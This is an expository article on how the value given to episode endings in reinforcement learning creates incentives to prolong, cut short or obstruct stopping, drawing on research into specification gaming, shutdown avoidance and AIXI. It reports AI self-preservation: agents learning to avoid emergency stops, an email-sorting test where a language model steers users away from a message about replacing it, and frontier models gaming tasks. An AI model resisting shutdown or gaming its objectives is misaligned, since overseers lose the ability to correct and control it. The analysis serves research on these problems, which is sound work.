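# Reward Values for Death and Other Endings, and the Perverse Incentives They Create

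## What a terminal state is and why its value must be chosen

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Many of its tasks end, as when a game finishes, a robot falls over, a patient dies or goes home, or somebody switches the program off. The rewards score what happens up to that point, but choosing between continuing and stopping also requires a value for the ending. If that value is wrong, the program may learn to prolong a bad situation, cut a good one short, or obstruct a person who wants to stop it. Health economists face the same problem when they score years of illness against years of health, because they have to decide where being dead falls on that scale.

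### Agents, rewards and episodes

The *agent* is the learner. At each step it is in some *state*, takes an *action*, receives a *reward* (a single number, which may be negative) and moves to a new state. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and it learns by changing this policy. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to finish. The agent's objective is to maximize the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over the episode.

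Hahsler's *MDP* works through a small textbook example in which an agent moves around a grid of four columns and three rows, with one square blocked. Two squares are exits, one with a reward of +1 and the other −1, and every other move has a reward of −0.04. The agent moves in its intended direction 80% of the time and otherwise slips sideways. The best policy heads for the +1 exit and has an expected return of about 0.75 from the starting corner. A policy that Hahsler generated at random reached neither exit before the simulation stopped after 100 moves, for a return of −4.

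Most objectives also discount the future. The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step it lies ahead. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The *Reinforcement Learning* chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes a discount factor of 0.9 as equivalent to a 10% chance of leaving the game at every step. Under this interpretation, a discounted objective already includes a random ending with a reward of zero.

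### Terminal and absorbing states

The two exits in the grid are *terminal states*. Once the agent reaches one, it acts no more and collects no further reward.

An *absorbing state* is another way to describe a terminal state. The agent can never leave it, and every step there leads back to the same state and gives the same fixed reward. If that reward is zero, the return is the same as if the episode had stopped. If it is some other number, r_term, the discounted rewards from then on add up to r_term/(1 − γ). *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State* (2023) uses this relationship. At γ = 0.99, for example, an ending with a value of −200 affects the agent's choices in the same way as a reward of −2 per step forever.

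An ending's value can come from a reward for the step into the terminal state or from a reward for the terminal state itself. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021), every terminal state is worth zero, but the step into it may carry a reward. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018), the program learns a reward, r_term, for the absorbing state, so the last step is worth its own reward plus γ·r_term/(1 − γ). Only the total, called the *terminal value*, affects what the agent does.

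### When an agent ends

The return an agent expects if it does not end now is its *continuation value*. An agent that maximizes its return ends when

**terminal value > continuation value**

and carries on when the inequality points the other way. Economists know this as an optimal stopping problem. QuantEcon, an economics teaching project, builds one from four ingredients: a discount factor, a rule for how the state changes, a reward for continuing and a reward for exiting. Whoever poses the problem in that form has to write the exit reward down.

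The simplest continuation is a constant reward r at every step for ever. Its value C is r + γr + γ²r + … Everything after the first term is just γ times the whole sum, so C = r + γC, which gives

C = r/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99 the formula multiplies r by 100. If r = −1, a state that is mildly bad at every step, continuing for ever is worth −100. The agent then does best to end at once if the terminal value is 0, and to continue for ever if it is −200. If the −1 represents a step of pain, a terminal value of −200 ranks endless suffering above every other outcome, even though each moment of it is scored as bad. Designers can easily arrive at such a value by adding a penalty for dying.

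The agent gains by delaying the ending even if it can't avoid it forever. Ending after n more steps is worth −100 − 100 × 0.99ⁿ. Ending now is worth −200, while ending 69 steps later is worth about −150, because discounting shrinks the −200 penalty faster than the −1 step rewards add up.

Whether −200 is a large number depends on the discount factor, which designers often pick for other reasons:

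| Discount factor | Worth of −1 per step for ever | Best choice if ending is worth 0 | Best choice if ending is worth −200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −10 | End | Continue |
| 0.99 | −100 | End | Continue |
| 0.995 | −200 | End | Tie |
| 0.999 | −1,000 | End | End |

The same arithmetic applies to the grid. When the penalty per move is 0.04, walking around to the good exit loses little reward. When the penalty is 3, the best policy in the square next to the bad exit is to step into it. The good exit is at least two moves away, so the best possible return by that route is −3 + 1 = −2, while the bad exit gives −1. Allowing for slips doesn't change this result.

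### Three ways an ending goes wrong

*Prolonging* happens when continuing brings more reward than an ending the designers wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent steering a boat in the game Coast Runners. Its designers wanted it to finish the race quickly, but they also rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track. It learned to go in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over. The endless −1 in the worked example is a worse form of the same failure, because the agent there prolongs something bad.

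*Ending early* is the reverse: the agent quits a task it could have finished, or cuts short a run that was worth having, because each further step lowers its reward more than stopping does. Research on training agents by imitation, such as *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), calls the two tendencies *survival bias* and *termination bias*.

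The remaining failure, *obstructing*, needs a second party: somebody other than the agent who can call a halt. Suppose this person will do so with probability p. Preventing it is worth p times the gap between the continuation value and the terminal value. With a continuation value of 100, a terminal value of 0 and a 10% chance of a stop, the agent gains by giving up anything less than 10 units of reward to keep the person from stopping it. If the gap has the opposite sign, the agent gains by provoking the stop, which is also interference. (Closing the gap is the idea behind proposals to compensate an AI for being shut down.)

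A model can obstruct its own replacement quietly, for example by telling a user to ignore an email. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built a test in which a language model sorts a user's email into messages to read and messages to ignore. In one message, a colleague suggests replacing the email assistant with a better one. In the control version, the colleague suggests replacing the user's Slack assistant instead. The score is how much more often the model tells the user to ignore the message about the email assistant than the one about the Slack assistant.

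An incentive to avoid being stopped is not always perverse. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) models a person who may end the agent's run early because of what it has done so far. The paper argues that avoiding termination and maximizing reward are aligned, because an agent that survives longer can collect more reward. That is right when the person stops the agent for doing bad work. If a passenger grabs the wheel whenever the car drifts, the car can avoid this by staying in its lane, which is what everyone wants. The alignment is much less clear when the person is finished or has changed their mind, because there is no bad work to correct. The paper also warns about learning from people whose preferences are biased or who set out to mislead the agent.

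All three failures can be *specification gaming*, which Krakovna and colleagues define as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count an action as specification gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation. Under either definition, the learning algorithm may be working perfectly. In the boat's case, the algorithm found the policy with the highest return, and the mistake was in the rewards.

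In their experiments, every frontier model gamed its task at least some of the time in most of the eight settings, and training models to reason raised the rate by 32% to 170% in four pairs of models. Newer models have since overtaken those tested, which included Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is good news about models that can work out what the writer of an instruction meant, but it does little for an agent that learns from rewards alone, because the agent has no other evidence of what its designers wanted.

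### Whose ending it is

An agent's own ending is a different event from the ending of a person it affects, but the mathematics makes the two easy to confuse. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, a terminal state is the last observation in a patient's recorded trajectory, with either a good or a bad outcome. The program then continues to the next record.

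A value of zero for future reward therefore means different things for different endings. When somebody switches a robot off for good, zero describes the facts, because the robot will do nothing more that anyone could score. When a patient dies, zero is a judgement about how death compares with the life the patient might have had. When a patient goes home well, zero leaves out the value of the years that follow, unless the designers include it in the reward for the final step.

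A person's ending also need not be terminal for the agent. For example, a program might serve a million subscribers and earn reward for each hour they spend with it. When one cancels, the program continues with the rest, so its objective doesn't treat the cancellation as an ending. But the program loses all the reward that subscriber would have brought in, so the objective penalizes cancellations even though it has no rule about them.

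### Why an unstated value is still a choice

If a designer doesn't choose a value for an ending, the program still uses one when it computes the return. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a recent textbook (Bista, 2026), the standard line of code counts no reward after a terminal state. Kostrikov and colleagues observe that many imitation-learning methods likewise give absorbing states a reward of zero, often implicitly. A value of zero can draw an agent towards an ending or away from it, depending on the sign of the other rewards.

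Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, ran an experiment that isolates the effect. They took an agent that already had a policy for landing a simulated spacecraft and trained it further with a supervisor that could hit an emergency stop. In this run they set the additional reward to zero throughout, including when the agent was stopped, so training should have left its policy unchanged. But the code treated each stop as a terminal state, and the agent learned to avoid being stopped, while its success rate at landing collapsed.

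This happened because treating a stop as terminal makes the agent forfeit all the reward it would otherwise have expected, and in this set-up that loss outweighed the incentive to follow the original policy. Pronovost and colleagues' remedy is to end the run but still count the estimated value of the next state, as though the task had continued. Their own method combines this remedy with an explicit penalty of 1 for each stop, which was far less disruptive than leaving the ending's value unassigned. The method succeeded about 99% of the time in most of their tests with delayed or missed stops.

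Something similar can happen when a task is described in words. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra that the task would evaluate its ability to play chess, and left a chess engine available. The model used the engine in all 20 games. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model can work out for itself, and the model used the engine in none of 5 games. Five games is a small sample, but the change is probably not due to chance. Hoang doubts that the first result was cheating, because the instruction had more than one reasonable meaning.

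The same doubt applies to endings. Calling a behaviour "specification gaming" implies that the designers intended something else, but designers who never considered what an ending was worth may not have intended anything in particular. Hoang could settle the matter with a paragraph of text, but a reward function needs a number, and if nobody chooses one, the value will usually default to zero.

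## When an ending is worth zero, the sign of the other rewards decides

An ending that designers leave at zero without thinking about it can still give an agent a reason to avoid it or seek it. Reaching the ending forfeits reward when further steps have positive rewards and avoids penalties when they have negative ones. Designers can switch an agent from one case to the other by changing only the step rewards.

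### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose an agent can stop now, for a terminal value of 0, or carry on for ever at an average reward of r per step, which is worth r/(1 − γ). Now add a constant c to the reward for every step. Carrying on becomes worth

(r + c)/(1 − γ) = r/(1 − γ) + c/(1 − γ),

while stopping is still worth 0. At γ = 0.99 and r = 0.5, carrying on is worth 50, so the agent continues. Subtract 1 from every reward and carrying on is worth −50, so it stops. A designer might make that change just for tidiness, for example to score a machine by how far it falls short of perfection instead of by the points it earns.

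In a task that never ends, the change really is harmless. Every policy's return moves by the same c/(1 − γ), so their order stays the same. It is also harmless if every episode lasts the same number of steps. The trouble starts when the agent can affect how long the episode lasts. The constant adds c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) to a run of n steps, so with c = −1 and γ = 0.99 a run of 10 steps loses about 10 and a run of 200 steps loses about 87. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number has no such effect, because zero times anything is still zero. To shift the rewards safely, a designer has to shift the ending too, by adding c/(1 − γ) to the terminal value or, equivalently, c to the absorbing state's reward at every step. (Terminal states need similar care in reward shaping.)

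Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, tested the effect of the rewards' sign on a task where the learner balances a double pendulum on a moving cart. Each step earns a reward of up to 10, and falling ends the attempt and is worth zero. Two learning algorithms, each run in two simulators, reached mean scores between 5,500 and 8,700. Subtracting 10 from every reward made them all negative, and the mean scores, measured on the original scale, fell to between 35 and 141, the lowest of which represents about four steps of balancing.

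Because the ending stays at zero, the subtraction changes the best policy. The best-trained agents earned about 9.4 per step before the subtraction, so afterwards keeping the pendulum balanced loses about 0.6 per step for as long as it stays up. Letting it fall loses only a few points in total, so the algorithms had found the better policy for their new rewards. The paper instead treats the collapse as a failure of learning, citing reward-shaping theory for the view that the subtraction should leave the best policy unchanged.

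### Death as missing probability

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general version of this result for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but it is useful for studying what a very capable reward maximizer would do.

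AIXI's probabilities for what it will observe next can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it bases its predictions on run forever without producing their next output, and no general method can identify them all in advance. Mathematicians call such a set of probabilities a *semimeasure*. For example, if AIXI gives one observation a probability of 0.6 and the only other a probability of 0.3, then 0.1 is missing.

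Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. In this theory, an agent is a rule that turns a history of actions and observations into the next action. If no observation arrives, the rule has no new input, so the agent never acts again.

They compare this with the more familiar picture of death as an absorbing state. Take any environment with missing probability and build a second one from it as follows:

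1. Add a new "death" observation, with a reward of 0.
2. Give it exactly the probability that was missing.
3. Once it has appeared, make it appear at every later step.

The probabilities in the second environment add up to 1. A policy's value there is a sum over possible futures, some of which contain the death observation. The futures without it have the same probabilities and rewards as in the first environment. In the others, every reward is 0 from the moment death appears, so those rewards add nothing to the sum. Each policy therefore has the same value in both environments, and a reward maximizer behaves the same way in both.

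The agent thus acts as though death had a reward of zero, even though nobody wrote a value for death into its program and the agent may have no concept of death.

Two theorems follow about the behaviour of an agent that already knows how its environment works. Both assume that at least one available action has a nonzero value. An action that leads to certain, immediate death has a value of 0 because all the probability is missing.

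If no reward is ever negative, the action with a non-zero value must have a positive one. That is better than the zero for death, so the agent never takes the fatal action. If every reward is negative, every action that leaves the agent alive has a negative value, so the agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available. With rewards from 0 to 1, the usual range in this theory, death is the worst outcome for the agent. Subtracting 1 from each of those rewards makes death the best outcome.

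The abstract describes the first agent as "dogmatically self-preserving", which goes further than the theorem. The theorem shows that the agent won't choose certain death, but it may still risk death for a higher reward. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a safe life gives a reward of 0.5 per step, for a discounted total of 50. If accepting a single 10% risk of death would raise the reward to 0.6 per step, the agent takes the risk, because its expected value is 0.9 × 60 = 54. The theorems also don't determine what happens when rewards are sometimes positive and sometimes negative, as they are in most real tasks. The agent then compares zero with its continuation value in each situation, and it may seek death in some and avoid it in others.

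### What a survivor learns about risk

AIXI itself doesn't know its environment and has to learn about it from experience. It learns the wrong thing about death.

Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses. Both predict the same observations in the same proportions while the agent is alive, but the first adds a 10% chance of death at every step and the second adds none. Each observation is therefore 0.9 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. After 50 steps, the odds are 1 to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 194 to 1, in favour of the second. If the first hypothesis is true, only about one agent in 194 survives that long, but each survivor is confident that it was never in danger.

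The calculation uses Bayes' rule. Only the agent's own death would count in favour of the risky hypothesis, and the agent can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that the odds on the risky hypothesis never rise, and that they fall whenever the agent survives a step on which it could have died. For AIXI, which favours short programs, the estimated probability of death on the path it follows eventually shrinks to zero, whatever the true risk.

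AIXI doesn't necessarily come to believe that it can't die, because an agent becomes convinced that it is safe only if it takes risks and survives them. Martin and colleagues describe an environment in which one action is always safe and the other is to jump off a cliff. An agent that values its life never jumps. On the safe path both hypotheses make the same predictions, so the odds it gives them never change, and it goes on believing that the cliff might kill it.

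So the self-preservation in the first theorem can fade, because the agent still ranks death last but stops expecting it. The same bias would work against a death-seeking agent with an unreliable method, since it would treat every attempt it survived as evidence that the method doesn't work. Martin and colleagues caution that agents people can build may behave differently from AIXI, but the selection effect doesn't depend on AIXI's impossible computing power. It affects any learner that only has data from times it survived, though a robot has better evidence if its designers record its crashes and train it on them.

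### Negative rewards as a tripwire

If the reward range determines the strength of an agent's incentive to survive, designers might use it as a control. Martin and colleagues suggest using the range as a *tripwire*, a safety mechanism that shuts an AI down before it becomes dangerous. Existing tripwire proposals require somebody to specify a condition that the AI must not violate, and a sufficiently intelligent AI might find a way around it. An agent with only negative rewards would need no such condition, because once it was competent enough to destroy itself, it would do so instead of improving itself further.

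They call the proposal tentative and admit that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a fairly safe way to destroy itself would be a serious design challenge. An agent that prefers any death to any life has no incentive to limit what else its death destroys. If it can't end itself directly, it gains by provoking someone else to do it.

There is also a problem of timing. This tripwire goes off when the agent learns how to die, and that need not be anywhere near the point at which it becomes dangerous. If dying is easy, the agent will be useless from the start. If dying is hard, the agent may become very capable in other ways before it succeeds. (Later work on shutdown-seeking designs faces the same difficulties.)

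### The 4×3 grid as the reward rises

A small example shows what lies between the two extremes. The grid that Hahsler solved comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Its chapter *Making Complex Decisions* keeps the exits and the sideways slips as they were, applies no discounting, and varies the reward for every other square. The thresholds differ between editions, and these are from the third:

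| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 exit |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the +1 exit and risk slipping into the −1 exit |
| −0.04 | Take the long way round to the +1 exit from the riskier squares |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk at all, however long it takes |
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits for ever |

The ranges have gaps between them because other policies are optimal there, six by the textbook's count. The first threshold is also slightly off, since solving the grid's equations gives a value nearer −1.65.

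In the top row of the table, the agent has the same incentive as the death-seeking agent, except that it gets −1 for leaving. The lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) show the best move from every square on a map. Even from the starting corner, the agent heads for the −1 exit, because it is four moves away and the +1 exit is five. The arrow in the square to the left of the −1 exit points towards the +1 exit, which looks wrong, because with a reward of −2 per step, stepping into the −1 exit is worth about −3.6 and heading for the +1 exit about −3.9.

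In the middle rows, the agent weighs time against danger. From the third square of the bottom row, the +1 exit is three moves away by a shortcut that passes the −1 exit, or seven by the long way round. At −0.04 per step the two routes are close in value, with Gao's calculation giving 0.651 for setting off on the long way and 0.632 for the shortcut. A slightly larger step penalty makes the shortcut better. When the penalty is almost zero, the agent becomes extremely cautious. In the square beside the −1 exit, it repeatedly walks directly away from the exit and into a wall until it slips up or down, because moving in that direction can't take it into the exit by accident.

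Once the reward for each step is positive, the agent stops trying to leave. Each step adds to a total with no upper limit, so the agent would lose reward by taking even the +1 exit. If a designer typed 0.04 instead of −0.04, the agent would wander around the grid forever.

The agent's behavior switches at exactly zero only because this grid has no discounting. At γ = 0.99, a reward of R per step forever is worth 100R, so the agent prefers staying to the +1 exit only when R is above 0.01. Because discounting limits the value of staying, small positive rewards don't necessarily trap the agent.

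### Rewards learned from demonstrations

In the examples so far, a person chose the sign of the rewards. In imitation learning, a program infers the rewards from demonstrations, and their sign can depend on a detail of the formula that its users never think about.

The usual method is *adversarial imitation learning*. One program, the *discriminator*, estimates the probability D that a move came from the expert and not from the learner. The learner's reward is calculated from D, and two common formulas are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Both rise as D rises, so both encourage the learner to imitate the expert. But since the ending is worth zero, the first also encourages the learner to stay alive and the second encourages it to finish, whatever the expert did.

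Kostrikov and colleagues show how the first formula goes wrong in a task with three states, a start, a midpoint and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the midpoint and then to the goal. The learner can also go back from the midpoint to the start. If it goes back once before finishing, half of its four moves are from start to midpoint, a quarter are back to the start and a quarter are into the goal. Half of the expert's moves are from start to midpoint and half are into the goal.

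The best possible discriminator compares these frequencies. A move from start to midpoint is equally common in both records, so D = 1/2. A move into the goal is twice as common in the expert's, so D = 2/3. The expert never goes back, so D = 0 for that move. With logarithms to base 10, the rewards are:

- start to midpoint: −log(1/2) ≈ 0.301
- midpoint to goal: −log(1/3) ≈ 0.477
- midpoint back to start: −log(1) = 0

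At γ = 0.99, the expert's own route earns 0.301 + 0.99 × 0.477 ≈ 0.77. Going back once earns 0.301 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.301 + 0.99³ × 0.477 ≈ 1.06. The discriminator gives the backward move the lowest possible score, but that score is zero, and the move lets the learner collect the first reward again. Going back and forth forever would earn about 15.

The expert's route has a higher discounted return than looping only if the first reward is less than (1 − γ²)/γ times the last. At γ = 0.99 that threshold is about 2%, and here the first reward is 63% of the last. By the same formula, a discount factor below about 0.73 would remove the incentive to loop, but the learner would then give very little weight to rewards ten steps away.

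Kostrikov and colleagues then tested how much of an agent's apparent skill comes from this bias. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls into a bad pose. They froze the discriminator so that D was 0.5 for every move, which gave the agent the same positive reward at every step. The agent saw no demonstrations, but it still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, and did better than a program trained to copy the expert's moves directly. A method can therefore score well without imitation when the task mostly requires staying upright.

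The bias does harm on tasks that the agent should finish. The team recorded people in virtual reality as they guided a simulated robot arm to touch one of three blocks, or to push one block next to another. The agent failed completely when trained with the always-positive reward and 600 demonstrations.

Kostrikov and colleagues have the discriminator score the ending too. They add a flag to each state's description. In the absorbing state, the flag is 1 and every other entry is 0. They then add steps in the absorbing state to both the expert's record and the learner's. If the expert finishes and the learner doesn't, those steps look like the expert's, and the discriminator rewards them. In the three-state example, even a discriminator that gave the absorbing state a D of 1/2 would make it worth 0.301 per step forever. The expert's route would then earn about 30, while endless looping would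 still earn 15. With this change, the robot arm learned both tasks quickly. Letting the algorithm learn the absorbing state's value step by step was much more stable than putting the infinite sum directly into the formula.

### Testing for the bias

Since the bias can raise or lower a score depending on the task, an ordinary benchmark may not reveal it. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave et al., 2020) isolates the bias with a pair of tests, both of which an unbiased imitator should pass. In each, the agent can alternate between two states until a limit of 10 steps, or move to a third state and end the episode early. Every reward in EarlyTerm+ is +1, so the expert keeps going, while every reward in EarlyTerm− is −1, so the expert ends the episode as soon as it can.

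They ran three implementations of GAIL, the best-known adversarial method. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random moves on EarlyTerm−. The third did the opposite. A researcher comparing GAIL with a new method could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which implementation they used.

A different kind of algorithm, which learns from comparisons between pairs of short clips, matched the expert on some runs and did no better than chance on others. The implementation compared only clips of equal length, which all earned the same total reward in these tests. The comparisons therefore carried no information, and the agent kept its initial reward function, whose sign came from random starting settings rather than from the algorithm's formula.

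### Several endings, one value

A weakness of Kostrikov and colleagues' absorbing state is that setting everything except the flag to 0 erases how the episode ended. Success and failure therefore lead to the same state and earn the same reward at every later step. At γ = 0.99, those later rewards count in total 99 times as much as the reward for the last step, so an agent loses very little by getting the last step wrong.

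*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* raises this objection and proposes a different reward, log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when a move looks more like the expert's than the learner's and negative when it looks less so. Suppose a perfect discriminator gives +1 for every expert move and −1 for every other move. An agent that loops must make a non-expert move for each expert move it repeats, so the gains and losses roughly cancel. At the last step before the goal, finishing is worth 1, looping forever is worth about −0.5, and quitting early by a non-expert move is worth −1. The ending can then stay at zero, because expert moves always earn a positive reward and all other moves earn a negative one.

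The experiments use five small grid tasks. In the first two, the episode ends only at the goal: an empty room, and a room with a locked door. The other three can also end in failure. In one, opening any of four doors ends the episode but only the red door counts. In another, the agent must open a red door before a blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode either way. The last has lava along the walls. These are the success rates:

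| Reward | Empty room | Locked door | Four doors | Red, then blue | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The 26% is about what an agent would get by opening a door at random, as the objection predicts. But the evidence is thin, because each figure comes from three training runs and 60 trials, and the learned-reward method was a re-implementation with a different learning algorithm from the original. The neutral reward also does only slightly better than the always-negative one on the four doors. A less drastic remedy would be to record in the absorbing state which ending occurred, so that the discriminator could tell a red door from the other three.

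The neutral reward has its own failure. Early in training, a discriminator can easily tell a clumsy beginner from an expert, so D is low, almost every reward is negative, and the agent learns to end its episodes early. Kostrikov and colleagues had already pointed this out. Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared eight reward formulas on six simulated robots, scoring each as a fraction of the expert's performance:

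| Reward | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| Always negative | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| Neutral | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 0.91 |

The first three robots can end an episode early by falling or leaving a healthy posture. HalfCheetah and Reacher run until time is up, whatever they do. Where the agent can't affect the ending, the formulas score almost the same, as the argument about constants predicts. Where it can, the negative and neutral formulas fail completely. (On the sixth robot, a two-legged walker, the neutral reward scored 0.32 and the positive one 0.97.)

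Wang concludes that the always-positive reward works well on typical control tasks and presents this as conflicting with Kostrikov and colleagues. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because staying upright is most of the task for the robots that can fall, and a reward biased towards survival encourages them to do that. The same reward scored 3% or less on every grid task.

A positive sign isn't sufficient even for these robots. One of Wang's formulas, e to the power D, always gives a reward between 1 and 2.72. It scored about 0 on Ant, 0.24 on Walker2d and 0.56 on Hopper. Other formulas with rewards between 0 and 1 matched the expert on all three. Wang suspects that the guaranteed reward of at least 1 causes the low scores, since the agent receives it even for moves that look nothing like the expert's. If that is right, too large a constant can keep the agent from learning to imitate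 the expert even when the constant's sign is correct.

### Undervaluing endings on purpose

Kobayashi's double-pendulum experiments lead to another proposal, for people who don't know the sign of their rewards or don't want to think about it. It is based on the premise that setting an ending's value too high is worse than setting it too low. If the value is too high, the agent may settle into failing as quickly as possible and never discover anything better. An agent whose endings are valued too low wastes time looking for alternatives, but it can still learn.

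The method therefore makes sure that the error is always of the second kind. Standard code counts only the last reward r at an ending. The new code counts

r + γV′ − U,

where V′ is the agent's estimate of what the final state would be worth if the episode went on, and U is a deduction that is never negative. The deduction shrinks when the agent was already in a steady situation, which it could have remained in indefinitely, because an ending there is less likely to mean that something went wrong. (Pronovost and colleagues' method for emergency stops has the same two parts.)

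With this change, mean scores on the double pendulum with all-negative rewards recovered to between 6,000 and 9,100. Leaving out the deduction and treating the ending as an ordinary step worked nearly as well with one of the two learning algorithms but failed with the other.

A test on a physical robot shows the difference between the three approaches more clearly. The robot, a chain of five motorized joints hanging from a bar, had to swing with all its joints in sync. Every reward was negative. An episode ended in failure if the current through any motor stayed above 1 ampere from one step to the next, but the reward did not depend on current. When endings were worth zero, the robot learned to overload its motors as fast as it could. It also kept overloading them when endings were treated as ordinary steps, because the rewards did not reflect what was ending its episodes. Only the version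 with the deduction learned to swing in sync, although each approach had just three training runs.

The method depends on most endings being failures, which is reasonable for a robot that falls over or burns out its motors. When the ending is the goal, the deduction is counterproductive because the agent gets less than it should for reaching the goal and keeps searching for something better. In a task with negative rewards where a simulated arm had to reach a target, one of the two algorithms scored −11.4 with the deduction and −7.3 without it.

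## Shaping rewards and time limits at the end of an episode

Many tasks give no reward until the agent succeeds, and an agent that starts out acting at random may never succeed. Designers therefore often add *shaping rewards* for progress. Both shaping rewards and time limits on training runs can change what an ending is worth, even if the reward for the ending itself stays the same.

### Paying for progress

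In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows which extra rewards avoid this problem.

In lecture slides on that paper, Klassen (2016) reduces the bicycle example to four squares in a row with a goal at the end. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which gives 100. Suppose a designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A step forward then gives +2 and a step back −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, repeating this forever gives more total reward than reaching the goal.

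The remedy is to give every state s a number, its *potential* Φ(s), which is higher for more promising states. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the four squares have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still earns an extra 3, but a step back now loses an extra 3. Going forward and back therefore gives a total reward of −2, the same as before the designer added the shaping reward.

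In a task that never ends, this kind of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It equals the immediate reward R plus γ times the best Q available in the next state (averaged over next states, if chance plays a part):

Q(s, a) = R + γ max Q(s′, a′).

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right:

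Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = [R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ max [Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)].

The first bracket is the shaped reward, so Q − Φ obeys the same equation in the shaped task that Q obeys in the original one. Q − Φ is therefore the value of each action in the shaped task. Shaping lowers the value of every action available in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so their order stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also prove a converse. Unless the designer knows more about how the task works, any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best in some task.

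The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, which the designer doesn't know. A rough estimate, such as minus the distance to the goal, can still shorten training a great deal. Wiewiora (2003) shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial estimates of each action's value already include the potentials. This explains why shaping helps without changing the goal.

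### The term left over at an ending

An episode that stops has a last state, and nothing after it cancels that state's potential. Over N steps, from s₀ to s_N, the discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)].

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away. The same happens to every potential in the middle, which leaves

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

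The agent can't change Φ(s₀), because it has already started. In a task that never ends, the other term, which contains the last state's potential, shrinks to zero as N grows, provided the potentials are bounded. In an episode that ends, that term remains and depends on which ending the agent reached and how soon. The last state's potential therefore acts as an extra terminal value, though the designer probably meant it to guide the agent and wasn't thinking about endings.

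*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) uses a choice between two exits to show how badly reward shaping can go wrong at the end of an episode. The state before the exits has a potential of 0.

| | First exit | Second exit |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 100 |
| Potential of the exit | 1,000 | 10 |
| Reward after shaping | 1000γ | 100 + 10γ |
| The same at γ = 0.99 | 990 | 109.9 |
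| Reward after shaping, with both exits' potentials set to 0 | 0 | 100 |

The agent prefers the worthless exit when 1000γ > 100 + 10γ, which means γ > 10/99, or about 0.1, and practically every discount factor in use is higher than that. These potentials are absurd because they rank the exits in the wrong order. But according to the theorem, no choice of potentials changes the best policy, which is why people feel safe using rough ones.

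Grześ finds the same problem in a two-agent, two-step game that can end with a reward of +10, −10 or +9. A large enough potential on the −10 ending creates a new *Nash equilibrium* there, a pair of strategies in which neither agent can do better by changing only its own.

### Setting the potential to zero

Setting the potential to zero at every state where an episode stops removes the leftover term, so every run's return changes by the same −Φ(s₀). The last step then subtracts the potential the agent had reached. An agent at a potential of 9 gets −9 on its final move, on top of the real reward for that ending.

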